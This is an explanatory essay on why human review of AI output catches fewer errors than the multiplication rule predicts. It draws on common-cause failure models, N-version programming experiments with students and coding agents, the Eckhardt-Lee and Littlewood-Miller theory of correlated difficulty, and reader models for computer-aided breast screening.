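# Correlation between human and AI errors and the limits of redundant review

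## What is a second check supposed to add?

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, a paralegal checks the dates an AI pulled out of a contract, or a translator corrects a machine's draft. Here, each scan, document or question is a case, and the reviewer is the person who checks the AI's output and can correct it. The argument for review is largely that the AI and the reviewer should seldom make mistakes on the same case, so very few errors should get past both. That expectation comes from reliability engineering, where it is called redundancy and expressed as a formula, and where it has long misled people.

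### Redundancy and the multiplication rule

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability, calls an element redundant if it has a backup to do its work when it fails. This is almost the opposite of the everyday meaning, "superfluous". A Boeing 747, for example, has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one. Downer traces the principle to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to get reliable computation from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority's result as true, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

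People serve as backups too, as with the two pilots on an airliner. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the idea to breast screening, where a program highlights suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. It treats the program and the reader as a redundant pair, each able to make up for some of the other's failures.

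A wrong answer from an AI usually looks much like a right one, so it is harder to notice than a dead engine. Complex machines need an extra device to detect that a component has failed and bring in the backup. Downer points out that engineers cannot give this device a backup of its own without starting an infinite regress, so they have to rely on it working. A human reviewer is both the detector and the backup, so a reviewer who could have solved a case adds nothing if they never notice that it needs solving.

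Now the arithmetic. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of cases, and a reviewer misses 10% of errors, whatever the case. Out of 10,000 cases the AI gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 90 of those and misses 10, so 0.1% of all cases end wrong. As a formula:

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(reviewer fails) = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

This is the multiplication rule. The share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects is the catch rate, here 90%.

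The rule is appealing because it turns two mediocre numbers into a very good one that nobody has to observe directly. In Downer's example, two components that each fail with probability 0.0001 over some period yield a system that fails with probability 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement. Hospitals use the same calculation. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) advises them on having a second person check high-risk drugs, and in *Independent Double Checks* it reasons that because such checks can detect 95% of errors, a 10% error rate can fall to 0.5%. But in studies listed in the same guidance, second checkers detected anywhere from 15% to 100% of errors, depending on the kind of error and how they checked.

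### What the rule assumes

The words "whatever the case" did a lot of work in that example. For any two events, related or not, the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the AI has failed)

The last factor, the conditional miss rate, equals one minus the catch rate in review. The multiplication rule replaces this factor with the reviewer's overall failure rate, which is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the AI's failure on a case does not change the probability that the reviewer will fail on it too.

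A table of the 10,000 cases shows the assumption. Here the reviewer "fails" on a case if they would miss a wrong answer to it.

| Independence | Reviewer succeeds | Reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The 10 cases that both get wrong are the joint errors. The 990 cases above them are harmless blind spots, where the reviewer would have missed an error but there was none to miss. Independence means only that the reviewer fails at the same rate in each row, here 10%.

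Keep both totals and rearrange the inside:

| Complete overlap | Reviewer succeeds | Reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 |
| AI wrong | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The AI still errs on 1% of cases and the reviewer still fails on 10%, but now the reviewer fails on every case the AI gets wrong. The catch rate is zero, and all 100 errors remain after review. The error overlap is the number of joint errors beyond what independence would produce, here 100 minus 10, or 90. Phi, a correlation between two yes/no variables, is one common way to express it. Anything between independence and this complete overlap is possible. The result can also be better than independence, because if the reviewer's 1,000 failures all fall on cases the AI gets right, the reviewer catches every AI error. The two separate error rates are not enough to determine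 which of these situations applies.

Testing the reviewer on ordinary work doesn't reveal the difference either. On the cases the AI gets right, the reviewer in the first table fails 10.0% of the time and the reviewer in the second fails 9.1% of the time, so the useless reviewer looks slightly better. A reviewer's value as a second check depends on the 100 cases in the bottom row, which have little effect on an average over 10,000 cases.

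Engineers who analyse human error in nuclear plants call this problem dependence. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain a method that grades dependence from zero through low, moderate and high to complete. The method has a special rule for a checker who stands at the operator's shoulder. If the two know and trust each other and the check uses no form, Whaley and Kelly consider dependence likely.

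Some hardware failures fall near the bad end of the scale. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. As Downer recounts, the industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it failed in the same way. Like the ash cloud, a case that is hard for both the AI and the reviewer can make both fail together.

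The word "independent" is ambiguous here because it can describe a procedure or a statistical property. ISMP calls a double check independent when two people work separately, neither knowing the other's result. Working separately removes one way an error can spread between them, but it does not guarantee that their errors are statistically independent. ISMP warns that errors with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label, often get past a properly separate check because the label is just as confusing to the second person.

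Hospitals seldom carry out independent double checks. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving drugs in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 administrations, but only 36 received an independent one. In 3,296, one nurse shared information that could sway the other. Across these 3,563 administrations, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, though the estimate (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) is compatible with a modest benefit.

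### Solving a case is not the same as checking an answer

A reviewer's error rate when solving cases alone is only a guide to how often they miss errors when checking, and the true miss rate may be higher or lower. In practice, it is still tempting to use the solo rate for the reviewer's 10%, because it is often the number available.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, gives the example of substituting a proposed solution back into the equation. A student who could never have found the solution can still see whether it fits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that AI models gained more from checking answers on Sudoku, where finding a solution takes a long search and confirming one does not, than on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where checking offers no such shortcut. In *Hard2Verify* (2025),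 models marked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps.

None of this automatically applies to a person reading a scan or a legal summary, who has no equation to substitute an answer into. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful, such as loosely defined modelling and research-level argument, have no easy check, and that checking them takes as much competence as doing them.

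The evidence on people is rather discouraging. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of human error research for people who build spreadsheets, reports that people write 95% to 98% of formulas correctly, but that inspectors working alone found only 50% to 60% of the errors that experimenters had planted. A later survey, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), put the average at 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Software inspectors working alone find a similar share of errors, 40% to 60%.

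These figures have different denominators, so they don't quite show that people are worse at checking than at doing. The 95% to 98% covers all formulas, most of them easy, while the 50% to 60% covers only the wrong ones. An inspector who passes all 96 good formulas in a sheet of 100 and finds two of the four bad ones has judged 98% of the formulas correctly but caught only 50% of the errors. The catch rate is what matters for review, and by that measure a 10% miss rate looks optimistic. At a miss rate of 40% to 50%, review reduces the AI's 1% error rate only to 0.4% or 0.5%, even if the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's.

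### Harmful corrections

The discussion so far assumes that a reviewer either fixes an error or changes nothing. Real reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones, and neither the solo error rate nor the miss rate measures how often this happens.

When most of the AI's answers are right, a reviewer who wrongly changes even a small share of them can add more errors than they remove. In the independence table, the reviewer corrects 90 of the AI's 100 errors. If the reviewer also changes 1% of the 9,900 correct answers to wrong ones, that adds 99 errors. The process then ends with 109 wrong cases, compared with 100 without review.

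Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted both the errors that reviewers fixed and the errors they added. Two groups corrected machine translations of scientific abstracts on natural language processing. One consisted of specialists in the field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit their own abstracts, and the other of translators and linguists. In the texts that both groups edited, the specialists fixed 255 errors (about 72%), left 68 untouched, changed 30 into something still wrong, and introduced 33 where the machine translation had been correct. These new errors made up a quarter of the errors in their finished texts. The translators and linguists fixed 194 errors (about 54%), left 131 untouched, changed 33 into something still wrong, and introduced 26. The comparison between groups is weak because the second group had only four people,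 but both groups added roughly one new error for every eight they removed.

A single accuracy score hides all this. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge whether answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles were correct. By design about 30% were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and another saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But Irons and colleagues also report how often each group accepted an answer, and simple algebra then gives approximate figures for the two kinds of mistake:

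| The group saw | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| An AI explanation | 81% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy differs by five points between the best and worst of these arrangements, but the catch rate varies by a factor of two.

The same thing happens when the reviewer is another AI. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. Accuracy did not rise significantly. It might have fallen if the model had changed more of the answers it mistakenly rejected, but in 15 of 18 cases it returned the same correct answer. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

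### Overlap and inattention

Reviewers often miss errors because they aren't really looking. According to ISMP, double checks usually fail because of habit, interruptions, too much trust in the colleague being checked, or a belief that somebody else will catch the error. In one simulation that ISMP cites, a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs about to go to the wrong patient. The detection rate was 15% with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity, though the evidence of the error was available in both cases.

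Overlap is a different failure, and a fully attentive reviewer can still suffer from it. If a tumour leaves no visible trace on an X-ray, staring harder will not help. Strigini and colleagues count any wrong decision as a failure of the reader, and they are careful to add that it may have been the best decision anyone could make from a misleading image. Panko's figures suggest the same in a humbler setting. The inspectors in the planted-error experiments looked at every formula. Yet across various spreadsheet studies, Panko's rough detection rates run from 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, to 40% to 60% for faulty formulas, to about zero for errors in the overall model, such as leaving out something that belonged there. An omission is not in any cell, so checking every cell will not turn it up. (Looking at a cell is no proof of thinking about it, of course, so some of the misses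 may still be lapses.)

The two failures also affect the arithmetic differently. Lapses that occur at random, regardless of the case, leave the multiplication rule intact and only increase its second factor. A reviewer who knows everything but misses a random tenth of the cases through inattention produces the independence table exactly, and a second reviewer with the same lapse rate would catch nine of the ten remaining errors. Strigini and colleagues use the term "simple redundancy" for this gain from repeating a task that is subject to random error. They distinguish it from diversity, the degree to which two checkers fail on different cases. Without diversity, repetition adds nothing. In the table of complete overlap, a second reviewer with the same blind spots, however alert, would leave all 100 errors in place.

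## Why do systems built separately fail on the same cases?

A second checker can share the first one's blind spots even when different people build it separately. Safety engineers put a lot of faith in separate development, first for reactors and later for software. In a 1980s experiment, 27 separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as chance would explain. A short proof from the same period showed that some overlap in failures remains even when the separation is perfect.

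### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The first systematic work on the problem was in nuclear power, where a plant may have two channels of sensors and circuits, either of which can shut the reactor down. *Common Cause Failures* (Rausand) defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a set time because of a single shared cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adds a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets the cause reach more than one component. For example, a flood can disable two pumps because they are in the same basement. The first guideline on modelling such failures appeared in a 1975 American reactor safety study, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen).

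The most widely used method is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that strike both channels at once. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers the shared causes. The second is the ordinary multiplication rule, applied to the failures that are left. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and 10% of its failures strike both:

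P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

Each channel fails on 0.1% of demands overall, but on about 10% of the demands on which the other fails. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, it would fail once in a million.

The second term contributes less than 1% of the total, so reducing the channels' separate failures barely lowers it. A third channel wouldn't help much either, since in the simple form of the model a shared cause disables every channel. Only a smaller β or fewer shared causes would lower the total substantially. In practice, the value of β is partly a matter of judgement. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, engineers answer a checklist about design and operation and convert the score into a value for β.

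This model works well for a flood, which either reaches both channels or doesn't, but it is less helpful when two computer programs in separate buildings give the same wrong answer.

### Writing the program several times

Programs fail because of design mistakes, not wear, so an identical copy contains the same mistakes, as the backup computer on Ariane 5 did. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way round this. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote settles disagreements. The idea is older than electronics. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, credit Charles Babbage as probably the first to advocate using two computers, though by "computer" he meant a person.

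By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two different programs to control its slats and flaps. Some advocates of this approach argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting among the versions would compensate for their errors. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on the versions failing independently, which no one had properly tested.

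*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment that exposed its ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set could have removed the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes/no results differed from those of a trusted reference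 program.

The 27 programs were reliable on their own. Six never failed, the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 inputs. In fact, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

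Some individual pairs were much worse than that tenfold average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of those and 613 others. By chance, the two would be expected to share less than one failure. Version 20 was right on 99.9% of inputs but would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 22 was the least reliable program, with 9,656 failures, yet it shared only 15 with version 6, when about 11 would be expected by chance. A program's own error rate was evidently a poor guide to how well it could back up another.

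The causes were ordinary mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because their programs used the check differently, one failed 231 times and another only 37, but the first failed every time the second did. Elsewhere, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program but only eight coincident ones, so programs can share a mistake and still fail mostly on different inputs.

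Programs can also fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson later reported that many coincident failures were of this kind, sometimes with the faults in quite different parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they looked at what each program was computing for the input in question. A difficult input can cause errors at different points in different programs.

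In Knight and Leveson's study, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They offered two explanations and did not choose between them. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When asked which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Alternatively, programmers may also make many mistakes that they don't share, but compilers and testing catch those more easily, so the shared misconceptions remain.

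### Objections to the experiment

The main criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them at length, somewhat angrily, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

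The critics said that their own later study at UCLA had reached a different result. Six teams wrote flight-control programs and removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This seems right, and it is the most important point in the exchange. Nobody had published the coincident failures of the UCLA programs, so no one could say whether those failures were independent.

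The 27 programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, against 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen for their difficulty. These rates do not support another criticism by Avizienis and his colleagues, that the programs were casual classroom work. The critics' stronger objection was that the programs were small and written by students, but the same was true in their own experiments. In the one relevant comparison available, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

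Critics also objected to the definition of failure. They wanted to count only matching wrong answers, because if three programs each give a different wrong answer, the vote at least exposes a disagreement. Knight and Leveson responded that a flight computer with no answer has still failed. The critics' point is stronger for human review, because a reviewer whose wrong answer differs from the AI's may still realise that the case needs another look.

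The best evidence against the critics comes from a repeat of the experiment by a NASA-led team under David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics. The team had four universities produce 20 programs, using methods close to those used at UCLA. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Evidence is still lacking for large systems written by professional teams.

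Knight and Leveson still found that redundancy improved reliability on average. When they combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. But multiplying the programs' separate failure rates would have predicted about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that the gain was only an average, and that some of the trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

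### Repetitions with AI-written programs

Writing a program 27 times was too expensive for most purposes until AI made it cheap. In 2026, two teams studied the question again.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if they failed independently.

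That comparison understates the overlap. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, chance would have produced about five coincidences, but there were 419. The Python programs and the Pascal programs also had 419 each. All three languages together had only 429, so these must be almost entirely the same inputs.

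Most of the errors came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Among pairs of failing programs written in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. A smaller group of errors came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Knight and Leveson had believed they had eliminated such ambiguity.

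Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios were flawless, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five languages on 224 programming-contest problems. It excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting achieved 24% of the gain possible with independent failures. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

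The overlap was stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On ordinary tests, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with about 72% on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation of chance treats all tests as equally likely to cause a failure, although some are harder than others. Knight and Leveson made the same simplification in 1986. It matters a great deal because uneven difficulty alone can make separate programs fail together.

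### Eckhardt and Lee's proof

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a task. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. This is also the probability that a program picked at random fails on that case.

Now pick two programs at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. This is separate development in its purest form, with no copying and no contact. On a given case x, the probability that both fail is

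θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

So on any one case the two really are independent. To get the overall joint failure rate, average θ² over all the cases that come up in use. Writing E for an average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The multiplication rule gives something else, namely (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. The difference between these two quantities is, by definition, the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies from case to case. Therefore

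P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across cases is never negative, so the joint failure rate is never below the independent value. Anyone who multiplies the error rates of two such programs is therefore assuming that every case is equally difficult, because only then are the two values equal.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and each condition applies half the time. Either coin lands tails 50% of the time overall, so the multiplication rule predicts two tails on 25% of tosses. The correct figure is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 26%. The coins do not influence each other, but an observer who doesn't know which condition applies and sees the first coin land tails has some reason to suspect the 60% condition, and so should think tails slightly more likely on the second.

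Statisticians call this conditional independence. Given the case, one program's failure carries no information about the other's. When the case is unknown, a failure is evidence that the case is a hard one, and that raises the probability of a second failure from E[θ] to

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

The correction is trivial for coins but can be enormous for rare errors, because the last term has a small denominator. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical task in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 0.0002. A majority vote of five programs would reduce that rate more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent, but the reduction is only about a hundredfold because some inputs are harder than others. Getting the rate below one in a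 billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. The multiplication rule can therefore be badly wrong even when the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail.

"Difficulty" here describes how a particular population of programs performs on a case. Other cases could be difficult for programs produced in a different way. The case of three points on a line, for example, was hard for students who had not thought through the geometry, but might have been easy for a surveyor.

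The result is also an average over random pairs of programs. A particular pair can do better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs will never fail together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, version 24 failed on 260 inputs, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of them. By chance, it would have shared only about one failure with all nine combined, so sharing none is closer to ordinary independence than to an unusual tendency to complement other programs.

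### Littlewood and Miller's generalisation

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population and so find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Suppose the two come from different methods, A and B, perhaps with different languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On any one case the failures are still independent, so both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaged over cases, this becomes

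P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if cases harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B, and zero if there is no such tendency. If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of that function, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, method A might fail on 1.8% of one kind of case and 0.2% of another, equally common kind, while method B does the opposite. Each fails on 1% of cases overall, so the multiplication rule predicts that both will fail on 0.01%. The true figure is 0.0036%, because each method is reliable where the other is weak.

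According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in a second experiment, which involved deliberately planted errors and which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They expect the correlation to usually be positive and see no way to justify assuming in advance that it is negative.

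Two methods are unlikely to have exactly the same difficulty function, and any difference makes joint failure rarer than Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies if the individual error rates are held fixed. We can't use the theory to predict how much rarer, because nobody knows the difficulty functions of a real system in advance.

The remaining option is to measure the pair together, which can be slow. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers must watch a system handle about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for the systems that must be most reliable, such as flight controls. Human reviewers fail much more often than flight controls, so measuring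 how often a reviewer and an AI err together takes far fewer cases.

### A worked example

A and B in Littlewood and Miller's formula need not be programs. Strigini and colleagues use the same covariance term for a radiology reader and a detection program. Let A be an AI and B the person who checks its work. Suppose that 2% of cases are hard, perhaps because the scan is blurred or the contract is badly drafted. The AI fails on 40% of the hard cases and 0.2% of the easy ones. The person fails on 80% of the hard cases and 8.5% of the easy ones. Within each group, the two fail independently.

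In 100,000 cases, these rates would produce the following:

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| AI fails | 800 | 196 | 996 |
| Person fails | 1,600 | 8,330 | 9,930 |
| Both fail | 640 | 17 | 657 |

Overall, the AI fails on about 1% of cases and the person on about 10%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 0.1% of cases, or about 99. In the table, both fail on 657 cases, or 0.66%. The person catches 339 of the AI's 996 errors, or 34%, compared with the 90% expected if the errors were independent.

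The AI and the person in this example have no training in common, and neither sees the other's work. Their errors overlap only because the same 2% of cases are hard for both. Those cases contain 800 of the AI's 996 errors, and the person misses 80% of those 800.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction. Keep the AI as it is, keep the person's overall failure rate at 9.9%, and change only which cases the person finds hard:

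| Reviewer | Fails on hard cases | Fails on easy cases | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard as the AI | 80% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Finds all cases equally hard | 9.9% | 9.9% | 90% |
| Never fails on the AI's hard cases | 0% | 10.1% | 98% |

The first reviewer leaves 657 errors in place, the second about 99 and the third about 20.

Dividing the cases into only two groups is a crude way to represent difficulty, and it probably makes the example too optimistic. Some of the 2,000 hard cases will be harder than others, and if the AI and the person struggle with the same ones, both will fail on more than 640. In the extreme, the person would fail on all 800 of the hard cases that the AI gets wrong, and the catch rate would drop to 18%, even though the group averages in the first table would be the same.

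## How does the reliability model change when the checker is a person?

In the worked example of hard and easy cases, the AI and the person worked separately, and a case ended wrong only if both failed on it. In ordinary review, the reviewer usually sees the machine's output, which can change what they decide. The reviewer also makes the final decision, so the result is wrong whenever the reviewer is wrong, even if the machine was right. Strigini and colleagues built a model that accounts for both differences.

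The example is again the breast-screening program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. The marks are meant to draw the attention of the person reading the X-ray, not to recommend a decision. To keep the algebra short, the model covers only patients who have cancer. The program fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer, and the reader fails if they don't call the patient back. Readers may fail on well over 10% of these patients.

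### When the two look separately

Suppose the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the program's marks and reconsiders. The parallel model divides this work into two steps. In the first, detection, someone has to notice the relevant feature. In the second, classification, the reader has to judge that it is suspicious. The machine helps only with detection, so there are two ways to miss a cancer:

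P(cancer missed) = P(neither notices it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader dismisses it)

For example, suppose the program overlooks 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and the reader dismisses 10% of the cancers that either of them notices. Without the program, the reader would miss the 20% they overlook plus a tenth of the other 80%, or 28% in total. With the program, if the two overlook cancers independently, both overlook only 2%. The reader then dismisses a tenth of the other 98%, so the total missed falls to 11.8%.

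If faint tumours tend to escape both the machine and the reader, 2% is too low. Strigini and colleagues therefore add a covariance term, as Littlewood and Miller did for pairs of programs:

P(neither notices it) = P(machine overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + Cov(machine's difficulty, reader's difficulty)

With a covariance of 0.05, both overlook the same 7% of cancers and the total rises to 16.3%. The program still helps, but less than one would expect from the separate error rates.

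Strigini and colleagues set out this model but decided that it was unsuitable. Readers may not consciously detect features first and classify them afterwards, and nobody knows how to observe what passes from one step to the other, so it would be very hard to measure how often a reader overlooks a cancer and how often they dismiss one. There are plenty of data on readers working without the program, but the same people may perform differently with it. A reader might also judge a feature differently because the program marked it. The reader and the program would then no longer fail independently even on a single case, and the covariance formula would not apply. Finally, a busy reader could look at the film and the marks together, which is quicker.

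Later evidence supports these doubts. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an analysis of 5,839 reports that 50 readers wrote about 59 cancer cases, with and without such a program. The program's marks made readers more likely to examine a feature, as intended. They also made readers more likely to consider features malignant, including many that the readers had noticed without the program. The marks therefore affected classification, which the parallel model leaves entirely to the reader.

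The same reports show another problem with the two-step picture. In about 13.5% of the recalls, the patient had cancer but the reader had picked out something else, so the decision was correct only by luck. The parallel model cannot account for these successes because it counts any cancer that nobody notices as a failure.

### When the reader sees the machine's output

The sequential model makes no assumptions about how the reader uses the marks. It needs only the reader's failure rate when the machine has succeeded and when it has failed:

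P(reader fails) = P(machine succeeds) × P(reader fails, given that the machine has succeeded) + P(machine fails) × P(reader fails, given that the machine has failed)

The last factor is the conditional miss rate. The multiplication rule has no term for the first product, which covers cancers that the machine marked correctly but the reader did not act on.

All these probabilities vary from case to case, so Strigini and colleagues propose sorting cases into classes of similar difficulty, applying the formula within each class, and weighting the results by how common each class is. Their example has two classes and uses invented figures that do not describe any actual product, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

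| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails, given that the machine has succeeded | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails, given that the machine has failed | 18% | 90% |

The system's failure rate follows directly:

Easy cases: 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18 = 0.143

Difficult cases: 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.605

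All cases: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189

In this example, the reader fails to recall 189 of 1,000 patients with cancer. The machine fails on 104 of the 1,000, and the reader misses 48 of those. The machine had marked the cancer in the other 141 patients the reader missed, so about three-quarters of the missed cancers have nothing to do with the machine's errors.

### What a better machine can achieve

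Suppose the designers can make the machine fail a tenth as often, but only on one class of cases. Easy cases are nine times as common, so improving the machine on those looks like the better choice. Strigini and colleagues calculated the results of both options. The last row of the table extends their calculation to a machine that never fails.

| Machine | System failure rate | Machine's failures per 1,000 cancers |
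|---|---|---|
| As it is | 0.189 | 104 |
| Ten times better on easy cases | 0.187 | 47 |
| Ten times better on difficult cases | 0.171 | 67 |
| Never fails | 0.166 | 0 |

The improvement on easy cases removes more of the machine's failures than the improvement on difficult cases, 57 against 37, but it prevents only about two missed cancers per 1,000, compared with about 18. This is because the reader does almost as well on easy cases without the machine's help, failing 18% of the time when the machine fails and 14% when it succeeds. On difficult cases, the reader fails 90% of the time when the machine fails and 40% when it succeeds.

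Strigini and colleagues call this difference t(x), where x is the case or class of cases:

t(x) = P(reader fails on x, given that the machine has failed) − P(reader fails on x, given that the machine has succeeded)

It is 0.04 for the easy cases and 0.50 for the difficult ones. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often either way. With this definition, the sequential formula for a class of cases becomes

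P(reader fails on x) = P(reader fails on x, given that the machine has succeeded) + P(machine fails on x) × t(x)

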